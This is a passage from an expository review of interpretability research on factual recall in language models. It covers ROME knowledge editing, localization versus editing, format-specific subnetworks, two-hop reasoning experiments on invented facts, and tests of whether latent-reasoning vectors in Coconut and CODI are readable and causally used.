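Suppose a layer stores only the number of legs of two animals. The key for "spider" is (1, 0), the key for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), and $W$ is (8, 1.5), so the layer returns 8 for the spider and 6 for the ant. We want to change the spider's value to 6. Changing $W$ to (6, 1.5) would do this, but the layer would then return 4.8 for the ant because the two keys overlap. ROME's formula gives (6, 3), which returns 6 for both animals. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so some interference remains.

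On 7,500 false facts, ROME always made the new answer more probable than the true one, and did so for 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before editing. For example, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented a vaccine, but it didn't describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

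Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, where tracing had found large effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Successful edits in the wrong place

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work better in layers where tracing finds more of that fact. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability $p$ an edit achieved:

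$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

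Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But tracing explained about as little when they tested paraphrases, used other editing methods, or erased facts instead of replacing them. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that closely resembles tracing. Even then, it explained only about 3 percent more of the variance.

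An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 units towards "eight", and an edit makes layer 9 add 5 units towards "six". The model now answers "six", although layer 5 is unchanged. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that it stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of them is weak evidence of where training put the fact.

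Tracing can still show which hidden states carry information about a fact, and Hase and colleagues don't conclude that it is useless. Which parameters to change is a different question.

### Answers that depend on an edited fact

If an edit replaced a fact that the model uses wherever it is relevant, other answers that depend on that fact should change too. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, give the example of changing the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The edited model should then give a different answer when asked who is married to the British Prime Minister.

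Their main test used chains of two to four facts, each of which GPT-J could recall separately. They changed one or more facts in each chain, asked about the end of the chain in three wordings, and counted the case as correct if the model answered any of the three correctly. MEMIT, in the table, extends ROME by spreading an edit over several layers.

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Whole question, immediate answer | Whole question, written reasoning |
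|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The edited models could usually state the new fact but rarely used it to answer the longer question. The edits may not explain the whole drop. Before editing, GPT-J could have answered some questions through shortcuts, such as a direct association between "British Prime Minister" and Carrie Johnson. A chain newly created by an edit has no such shortcut, and models often fail to combine even genuine facts without one.

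ROME also ties the new fact to the key that the subject's name produces. If the edited fact is the second hop, its subject is the bridge entity, which isn't in the question. The model may identify that entity only after the edited layer has run, or represent it in a way that doesn't match the key. Written reasoning should solve this problem by putting the name into the text. It raised ROME's score from 7.4 to 19.9 percent, but that is still half the score before editing, so the edited facts seem to have been harder to use than the original ones.

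Zhong and colleagues did much better with a method that doesn't change the parameters. It stores the edits as text, has the model split the question into parts, and checks each tentative answer against the stored edits. The model then uses the same list of edited facts for every part of the question, as it would with a knowledge base.

### The same fact in different question formats

A well-designed knowledge base has one record for the capital of France, and every query about the capital uses it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models have this property, which they call task-invariance. They asked about 230 facts in six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true.

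They first followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 checkpoints saved during its training. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably answers about fact $f$ in format $t$. Let $E(f,\bar t)$ be the first at which it does so in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the first at which it can answer about at least a quarter of all the facts in format $t$. If all formats draw on one store, then

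$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\, E(\cdot,t)\big).$$

Suppose the model can complete "The capital city of France is" at step 70,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000. By then, it should also be able to pick Paris from a list.

Elhelo and colleagues excluded cases that couldn't test this prediction, such as the format in which a fact first appeared. In 47.9 percent of the remaining 1,031 fact-format pairs, the fact did not appear by the predicted checkpoint. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3 percent.

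These figures probably overstate how much of the storage is separate. A weakly learned fact may be enough for the model to choose between four options but not to produce the answer, even if it uses the same store for both formats. The results partly fit this explanation. Excluding true-or-false questions as the target, facts that had appeared in a format with given options carried over to another format on time in only 3 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the formats. Facts that the model could already produce itself carried over in 40 to 90 percent of cases. Differences in difficulty explain the failures in this second group less easily.

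A statistical test on the same model also rejected a simple shared store. The test splits the log probability of the right answer into parts:

$$\log P = m + a_f + b_t + c_{f,t} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $a_f$ depends only on the fact, $b_t$ depends only on the format, and the noise is the variation between wordings. Elhelo and colleagues reason that $c_{f,t}$, which depends on the combination of fact and format, should be zero if there is only one store. This term explained 23 percent of the variance in the final model. But log probabilities can't rise above zero, so a fact the model has learned very well will score close to zero in every format, while the score of a less well-learned fact can still vary a lot. That alone would make $c_{f,t}$ nonzero, even with a single store.

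### Masks for one fact in one format

Removing parts of the model gives more direct evidence. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) trained masks that select a small share of a model's parameters (under 2 percent on average) whose removal suppresses a chosen set of facts and little else. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each part that the search could remove. Training adjusts continuous scores, so that gradients can guide the search, and rounds them to zero or one when it applies the mask.

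Elhelo and colleagues adapted the method to single facts in single formats. Their masks select neurons and attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}.$$

Suppose the target is the capital of France as an open question.

- **Necessity** ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}}$): with the selected parts set to zero, the probability of "Paris" should fall to the level of chance. For multiple choice, the probability should move to the wrong options, so that the model gives a wrong answer instead of losing the ability to use the format.
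- **Sufficiency** ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}$): the researchers replace "France" in the question with meaningless letters, then patch in the selected parts' activations from the original question. The model should answer "Paris" again.
- **Specificity** ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}$): neither change should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.
- **Sparsity** ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$): the mask should select as few parts as possible.

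For each fact, they trained one mask per format, and no mask could reuse parts that an earlier mask had selected. They then tested the masks on new wordings and, to check specificity, on other facts not used in the search. This part of the study left out sentence completion and added two-hop questions.

Elhelo and colleagues give an example about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B. Removing a mask reduced accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Patching the selected activations into the corrupted question recovered 69 to 102 percent of the lost accuracy. They found the same pattern in the other three models they tested, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

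They argue that this rules out a shared store with a separate mechanism for reading it in each format. Removing part of the store should harm the fact in every format, and removing a reading mechanism should harm every fact in that format, but neither happened. However, the training penalises a mask for selecting anything that other formats need, so a shared part could exist without appearing in any mask. The masks show that some of what supports a fact is specific to a format, but not that all of it is.

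Masks for choosing the wrong option and for true-or-false questions tended to reduce performance on their target questions less than other masks did, or to affect other questions more, which suggests that these formats share more with the other formats.

If the result holds, the knowledge-base analogy would mislead developers. A test in one question format can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do in another. An edit or deletion aimed at open questions might leave the old fact available in multiple-choice questions.

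### Written reasoning uses other formats' parameters

Elhelo and colleagues repeated the removals while letting the models write out their reasoning. For questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own mask reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly and by 12 to 30 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first.

They also removed masks belonging to other formats, choosing for each fact the one that did the most damage. Direct answers lost at most 8 percent, while answers after written reasoning lost 11 to 31 percent. So written reasoning made the model depend less on the parameters for the format in question and more on those for other formats. This could help explain why models can recall some facts only when they reason in writing. A model that can't pick the right country from a list may still be able to write "The Kharga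 Oasis is in Egypt" and then use that sentence to choose.

Some of the extra damage may simply be due to the length of written reasoning. It can run to 200 tokens, which gives a damaged model more opportunities to make a mistake that affects its answer. Removing equally large random sets of parts would show how much length contributes.

If the explanation is right, a written step can affect the model's answer even if the model uses different parameters when it answers directly. That complicates tests that remove a reasoning step from the parameters and then ask for a direct answer. If the answer does not change, the removal may have affected the fact only in the form in which the model had written it.

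### Several routes to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the layers a model needs to recall a fact, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first looked for the earliest layer after which the hidden states for "Angela Merkel" needed no further processing. To find it, they copied the states from a given layer into all later ones and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the earliest layer that worked was around layer 5 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B.

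They then searched for layers that the model could skip. In the skipped layers, they inserted hidden states from a version of the prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. The remaining layers form a path, and most paths had several layers. A third of the paths in LLaMA and 79 percent of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer along the way.

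When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a different path for 80.1 percent of facts in LLaMA and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper in the model. Paths counted as different if they were not identical, so two different paths can share layers. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the models use the later paths in normal runs.

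One possible explanation for why tracing and editing disagree is that recall takes several steps. If so, an edit can succeed by changing any step the model needs, even one that doesn't store the fact.

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined hidden states instead of parameters in *From Parameters to Answers*, a September study. They used questions about which continent a country is in, and tried to separate two kinds of information at the end of the question: which country it asks about (routing) and which continent is the answer (content). To find the routing direction for two countries, they subtracted one question's hidden state from the other's and removed the part that represented the continents.

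In Qwen-2.5-3B, this direction identified the right country of the pair in every layer, but deleting it clearly harmed the answer only in layers 28 to 36, the last quarter of the model. Moving the hidden state to the other country's side at layer 32 shifted the later content towards the other continent but changed only 15 of 96 answers, while replacing the entire hidden state changed all 96. The direction can therefore steer what the model retrieves, but it only partly determines the answer.

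Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content was the same for different forms of answer. They measured the difference between "Africa" and "Asia" in questions that required a noun and added it to the hidden states for questions that required an adjective. This moved the answer from "African" towards "Asian" in all three models tested. The same method rarely worked when the prompt assigned each continent an arbitrary code, such as "dax" for Africa. Only one of the 11 sets of codes that the models could use correctly passed the test.

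All three studies suggest that recalling a fact is more complicated than reading one entry from one layer. They differ on how much different questions share. The noun and adjective questions seem to use the same content, whereas Elhelo and colleagues found separate parameters for different formats. Both findings can be true, since different parameters could write the same content into the hidden state. A noun and an adjective are also more alike than an open question and a true-or-false judgement.

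### Could redundancy alone produce separate masks?

Simple redundancy can't explain the results by itself. If a model stored several interchangeable copies of a fact, each serving every format, a search might select a different copy for each format. But removing one copy wouldn't reduce accuracy, because the others could still supply the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 89 percent.

The small overlap between the masks is easier to explain. When Elhelo and colleagues retrained the masks without the rule against reusing parts, the neurons selected for two formats still had an average overlap of only 0.05 (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either mask), compared with 0.004 for random selections from the same layers. But they also cite a suggestion by Bayazit and colleagues that different sets of parameters can encode the same knowledge. If so, two masks could barely overlap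 even when both formats use the same store.

Separate searches for the same fact can find different masks when the fact depends on many parts of the model at once. If ten neurons each add one unit towards an answer and the model needs at least eight units to give it, removing any three of the neurons is enough to lose the answer. Three searches could then find three masks with no neuron in common.

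The specificity of the masks is stronger evidence, but a shared computation might imitate that too. Imagine two neurons that contribute to the right answer in both formats:

| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | +2 | +1 |
| Neuron B | +1 | −1 |
| Effect of removing both | −3 | 0 |

Suppose two neurons each affect answers to both open and multiple-choice questions, but their effects on multiple choice cancel out. A mask containing both neurons would then look specific to open questions. Testing on new wordings might not expose this, because the effects could cancel there too. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, a search may well find such combinations.

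Removing random halves of each mask would help to check whether its specificity comes from cancellation. That would be the case if the halves harmed other formats although the whole mask didn't. Researchers could also train separate masks for two groups of wordings in the same format. If those masks were as specific as the ones for different formats, format would not explain the separation. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating the search within one format, excluding the parts already found, to see whether other sets of parts can support the same fact.

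## Experiments that train the model under study

Even careful filtering can't rule out that a model's training text already contained the answer to a two-hop question. Some researchers therefore train their own models on invented facts. They know everything the models have seen, can decide which facts appear in chained questions, and can examine the models at any point in training. However, most of these models are small and trained very differently from commercial models.

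### Learning to chain facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, and each links it to a randomly chosen entity, for a total of 40,000 facts. A chained question gives the model an entity and two relations to follow, and it has to name the entity they lead to. Because the facts are random, the model can't guess the answer from a name or from what is usually true.

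Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on many chained questions built from 95 percent of them. After about 14,000 steps, the model answered over 99 percent of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new chains of the same facts had never exceeded 9.2 percent. After about 50 times as many steps, that accuracy approached 100 percent, a kind of delayed generalization called grokking. If training had stopped at 14,000 steps, the model would have seemed unable to chain facts.

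Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. Training included about 274,000 chained questions, or 7.2 for each fact that could appear in one. A model that memorises everything has to store the answers to these questions as well as the 40,000 facts. A model that chains facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay, which penalises large parameters, gradually favours the more compact solution. As this account predicts, more chained questions per fact and stronger weight decay both made the change happen sooner.

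The second copy of the facts is necessary because the layers run in a fixed order. The lower layers look up the first fact and represent the bridge entity by layer 5. The upper layers then have to look up the second fact, and they can't use the copy stored below them.

During the long period before the model could chain facts, the logit lens could already read the bridge entity from layer 5. Replacing that hidden state had little effect on the answer at first, but a much larger effect once the model could chain facts. So the model had been representing the bridge entity without using it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found the same in a similar experiment, where the lens decoded the bridge entity of practised facts 92.1 percent of the time while the model was still memorising. They attribute this to the transformer reading from left to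 right. After the first relation, it can't tell whether a second will follow, so it prepares the answer to the single-fact question either way.

Ye and colleagues also trained a model on chained questions alone. It still learned to answer new chains, though later. First-hop results were never the answers to its training questions, so training did not require the model to represent them in a form that a lens could read.

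### The second hop needs practice

Wang and colleagues kept 5 percent of the facts out of all chained training questions. Their model could recall these facts individually but never learned to chain two of them, even after 2 million training steps. That result doesn't show which of the two hops failed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the hops separately, using a split that Ye and colleagues had introduced. Of their 40,000 invented facts, 38,000 could appear in chained training questions ("practised" facts in the table) and 2,000 appeared only on their own ("isolated" facts). They trained the model on all 40,000 facts individually and on 273,600 chained questions.

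| Test split | First hop | Second hop | Accuracy on new chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Test-OI | Isolated | Practised | Over 80%, reached later |
| Test-IO | Practised | Isolated | Almost zero |
| Test-OO | Isolated | Isolated | Almost zero |

Suppose a model has learned that spiders have eight legs, but only as an isolated fact. It can identify the spider as the animal that spins webs and say how many legs a spider has, but it fails when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It would succeed if it had practised the fact about legs in another chain, such as one about the animal that frightened Miss Muffet.

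Whether a model can use a fact in a new reasoning chain can also depend on the fact's role in training. Ye and colleagues trained a model with certain facts used as first hops but not as second hops, and it failed on exactly the new chains that needed those facts as second hops.

To find out why an isolated first hop can work, Zhang and colleagues patched the layer-5 state representing the bridge entity in a chained question, replacing it with a state from a different single fact whose answer was the same entity. If the model represents an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it, the final answer should stay correct. Early in training, the answer usually became wrong. Patches from practised facts began to work as accuracy on Test-II rose, and patches from isolated facts began to work later, as accuracy on Test-OI rose. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy,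 so the model's answers depended on that state. The model therefore seems to learn a common representation for each entity, which a practised second hop can use whatever the first hop was.

An isolated second hop fails for a different reason. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only turn it into an output word, so the upper layers don't need to store the fact themselves. Two tests support this explanation. A linear map could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for chained questions. In layers 6 to 8, blocking attention to the subject's position hardly affected performance on single facts, whereas blocking attention to the bridge entity's position reduced accuracy on chained questions to nearly zero.

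Wang and colleagues found an exception that fits this account. For example, a model that had to compare two people's ages also succeeded with isolated facts. It can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each.

### Running the same layers twice

If the failure occurs because the upper layers lack the facts, giving those layers access to the facts should fix it. Zhang and colleagues first trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplying the entity and relation as hidden states. This substantially improved accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO without training on any new chained questions.

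They then made the top four layers share the parameters of the bottom four, so that the model runs the same four layers twice and can use the same stored facts for both hops. They tested this looped design in two styles of transformer, on invented facts and on sentences built from Wikidata. Accuracy on Test-II was 99 or 100 percent in every case.

| Looped model | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|
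| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 98% | 74% | 62% |

An appendix to the same paper gives lower figures for the looped model, 80 percent on Test-OI and 60 percent on Test-OO, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Extra capacity can't explain the improvement, since sharing halves the number of separate layers. The model also began to represent bridge entities in the format of its early layers. The cosine similarity between a bridge entity's state at layer 5 and its state at layer 1 rose from about 0 to 0.81.

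This is stronger evidence than a lens or a single patch can provide, because the explanation predicted which change would repair the model. The explanation may still be incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues trained the lower and upper layers separately on all the single facts, without sharing parameters, accuracy was high on Test-IO but only 25 percent on Test-OI and 15 percent on Test-OO. Sharing parameters therefore does more than give the upper layers a copy of the facts.

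### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, studied the harder case of training with no chained questions. The model learns that $a$ leads to $b$ and that $b$ leads to $c$, but nothing requires it to treat $b$ as the same thing when it is an answer and when it is an input. They added examples in which the model must repeat $b$ when given it. With this "identity bridge", models in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all the unseen chains in the simplest version of the task. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine.

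Lin and colleagues explain this success with a much simpler model, which adds up one row of scores for each token in the question:

$$\text{scores}(x_1, \dots, x_s) = \sum_{t=1}^{s} W_{x_t}.$$

Here is a version with made-up scores:

| Token | spider | ant | eight | six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spins webs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| which animal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| spider | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| how many legs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

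"Spins webs" and "which animal" add up to (3, 1, 1, 0), so the answer is "spider". "Spider" and "how many legs" add up to (3, 0, 5, 4), so the answer is "eight". "Spider" alone produces the answer "spider", as the identity bridge requires. For the two-hop question, "spins webs", "which animal" and "how many legs" add up to (3, 1, 5, 4), and the model correctly answers "eight".

That answer depends on the 1 in the "eight" column of the "spins webs" row, without which "eight" and "six" would tie. No training example pairs "spins webs" with "eight". The value arises because gradient descent tends towards solutions in which rows share structure. The identity examples lead to high values for both "spider" and "eight" in the "spider" row. The "spins webs" row also needs a high value for "spider", so its value for "eight" rises too. For the simplest version of the task, Lin and colleagues prove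 that this model gets every unseen chain right when trained with the identity examples and every one wrong without them.

A model that associates webs directly with eight legs can answer without looking up how many legs a spider has. Two-hop tests try to exclude this association. Inventing the facts ensures that the model can't have read the combined answer, but training can still build a shortcut from the separate facts, so a correct answer to an unseen chain is not enough to show that the model took two steps.

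Full transformers may use the same shortcut, since their scores have a similar structure and GPT-2's accuracy fell similarly as the task grew more complex. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting values helped GPT-2 with the more complex versions. They also brought the hidden state after the first hop closer to the one for the bridge entity, as one would expect if the model were taking two steps.

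Lin and colleagues also looked for direct associations in pretrained language models. After fine-tuning the models on single facts, they used prompts that left out the middle relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". The probability of the author's birthplace rose, especially for questions the models had learned to answer correctly. This could reflect a direct link between the novel and the city, or a model might infer that the prompt refers to the author, since a novel can't be born, and then go from novel to author to birthplace.

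### Invented facts in pretrained models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. They wrote 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models to answer the question that combines the two facts, with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the individual facts.

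All four models recalled the single facts well and could usually combine the unpractised pairs when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Throughout training, the two models with public weights assigned the correct city about the same low probability as a randomly chosen city.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways to improve Llama's accuracy. They trained the first facts into its lower layers and the second facts into later ones, so that the model would retrieve them in the right order. This didn't help, so retrieving the bridge entity too late can't be the whole explanation. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

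The model had some success when both facts were in the prompt or had appeared in the same training document. The second result is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning, because the model could have learned from the document to associate Russ with Showing directly.

Llama could also chain an invented fact with a natural one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such data sets, the model recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the natural ones. It answered about 20 percent of the chained questions correctly without written reasoning, which is clearly above chance.

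They call this definitive evidence of two-hop reasoning because no shortcut could have produced it. That seems too strong given the identity-bridge results, since fine-tuning might have linked the person directly to Scala's creator. A few names may also have given hints. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, one of their examples, was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a Finnish surname. But a name can't reveal a favourite programming language, so the model must have combined what it learned from separate texts in some way.

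### Natural facts and larger models

The difference between practised and isolated facts may explain why the two kinds of question had such different results. The fact that Martin Odersky created Scala probably appears in many contexts in pretraining text, including some that refer to Scala indirectly. Questions that pair an invented person with a natural second fact would then resemble Test-OI, where small models succeed, while questions built from two invented facts, neither practised in a chain, would resemble Test-OO, where small models fail.

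Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can chain two facts if either one is natural, but in their experiment the natural fact was always the second. If the split is the right explanation, a natural first fact followed by an invented second one should fail, as in Test-IO. Testing this would be a fairly easy way to find out whether the result from small models applies to large ones.

The identity bridge fits these results less well. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies the bridge, because pretrained models can repeat words. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested could surely repeat "Hay", yet they couldn't chain two facts through it. The ability to repeat a word may help, but it doesn't seem to be enough for models to chain facts learned in fine-tuning.

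Practice during training could also help explain why models chain natural facts much better through countries than through years. Text often describes a country indirectly and then gives its capital or anthem, but less often asks what happened in the year someone was born. Nobody has tested this explanation by counting such passages. Failures with invented facts don't establish a general limit on chaining facts, since Gemini 3 Pro could often chain unrelated natural facts.

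Longer chains are harder for small models too. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two to four hops. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Introducing the material in stages reduced the data needed but didn't solve the problem. These results are consistent with the steep decline in large models' performance as chains get longer, though errors in recalling individual facts would also produce a decline.

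The exact figures are unlikely to carry over. Small models are trained repeatedly on the same random facts, usually with one token per entity, whereas natural facts follow patterns and appear in many wordings. Ye and colleagues call their findings preliminary guidance for this reason. The structural problem is more likely to carry over, because any transformer with separate parameters in each layer needs the second fact to be available after it has found the bridge entity. A large model may often solve this by storing facts redundantly. Another solution is to loop the layers, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does, but outside researchers can't check whether looping helps that model in the same way.

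### Models that reason in vectors

Latent reasoning models are another case in which researchers control the training, though here they change how the model reasons instead of what it knows. An ordinary language model turns its final hidden state into a word, then reads that word as its next input. Coconut and CODI, the two designs that researchers have studied most closely, skip the word. If $h_t$ is the final hidden state at one step, the next input is

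$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

In Coconut, $g$ leaves the vector unchanged, and in CODI, $g$ is a small trained network. After a fixed number of these steps, usually six, the model goes back to generating words and gives its answer.

Both designs use written reasoning in training. Coconut's training starts with complete written steps and gradually replaces them with vectors. CODI trains written and vector reasoning together and aligns their hidden states just before the answer.

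Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first checked whether latent reasoning models built from GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B needed their vectors. On two sets of logic questions about which categories things belong to, the models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors.

Coconut had seemed to benefit from reasoning with vectors. With GPT-2 on ProsQA, the harder dataset, it scored 98.0 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for a model trained to answer immediately. But Coconut had also been trained on written reasoning steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after reasoning with vectors. The advantage of vectors over immediate answers disappeared for Coconut and was at most 0.3 percentage points for CODI, so the improvement had come from the training rather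 than from extra computation when answering.

The models needed their vectors for arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Reading Coconut's vectors with a logit lens gave 30, then 40, then 70, the expected intermediate results and the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete expected solution for 65 to 93 percent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model.

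The upper figure comes from one model, Coconut with GPT-2, and all the figures in the range allow numbers in a calculation to come from the question. When every number had to appear in the vectors, the share was 65 percent for that model and 8 to 17 percent for the other three. The search was still fairly selective. It found solutions from other problems in 2 to 8 percent of cases, even with five attempts, and found expected solutions in only 24 to 36 percent of problems the models got wrong.

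Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. For Coconut with GPT-2, they found a solution that passed all three such checks at every step in 67 percent of correct cases. This shows that the vectors follow the calculation, but not that the answer depends on them, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

### The same patterns without feedback

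If the decoded steps come from feeding vectors back into the model, they shouldn't appear in a similar model without that feedback. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained such a model as a control. It went through the same training stages as Coconut, but its extra inputs were learned tokens that stayed the same for every question. They also trained a version of Coconut with its training stages partly shuffled.

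Earlier researchers proposed that Coconut searches several routes through a logic problem at once, because its vectors first favoured several candidates and later concentrated on the right one. The control with fixed tokens showed the same pattern. On arithmetic, the control's extra positions contained the expected intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Similar patterns appeared in a model trained only to reason in writing. Aswal and colleagues say in their introduction that the patterns appear even in untrained models, but in their results plain GPT-2 scored close to zero on both patterns.

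This makes the patterns poor evidence that feedback causes a particular kind of reasoning. They could still reflect real intermediate results, since the control can also compute at its extra positions. Whether the answer depends on those results is a separate matter, which Aswal and colleagues tested by removing the extra inputs:

| Model | Logic, with | Logic, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
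|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, shuffled stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On arithmetic, removing the vectors lowered the control's score by 5 points and CODI's by 16, although the control's intermediate results were easier to read. The shuffled version of Coconut improved without its vectors. The readability of the steps is therefore a poor indicator of how much the model depends on them.

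Strengthening certain directions in Coconut's vectors changed its answers on the logic questions, even though removing the vectors entirely had almost no effect. Aswal and colleagues conclude that dependence on the vectors is a matter of degree.

### Changing one vector at a time

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) set one vector at a time to zero in models with up to 4 billion parameters. On arithmetic, this changed 10 to 20 percent or more of answers in several models, and some steps mattered much more than others. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10 percent. A vector of zeros is an unusual input, so some of the changes may reflect general disruption.

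They also measured how changing step $t$ affected the model's predictions at a later step $s$:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(p^{(s)} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{changed at } t}\big)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. In written reasoning, each step mainly affected the next. In latent reasoning, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early vector straight to the last. So even if a lens decodes 30, 40 and 70 in order, the model may not have passed each result to the next vector.

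Li and colleagues also got different results for when a model settles on an answer, depending on how they measured it. On yes-or-no questions, scoring the two answers directly suggested that the model favoured one from the early steps, while reading the vectors through a separate prompt showed support for both until the last step.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describe latent reasoning vectors as faithful encodings of the reasoning. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that a linear map could largely recover the hidden states of written steps from these vectors. But removing all the vectors changed only 10.7 percent of answers. Replacing them with the vectors from another question changed 2.5 percent, whereas replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95 percent. These models seem to have relied mostly on the question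 itself.

Chang and colleagues changed up to 24.1 percent of answers by adjusting an early vector to make the right answer more likely. This shows that the vectors can affect the answer, but the researchers used the right answer to choose the direction of the adjustment, so the result provides little evidence about what the vectors normally do.

Larger latent reasoning models could be harder to interpret. Coconut and CODI learned from written steps, which encourages their vectors to resemble words and numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a lens may not work on models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining, where nothing ties each vector to a written step.
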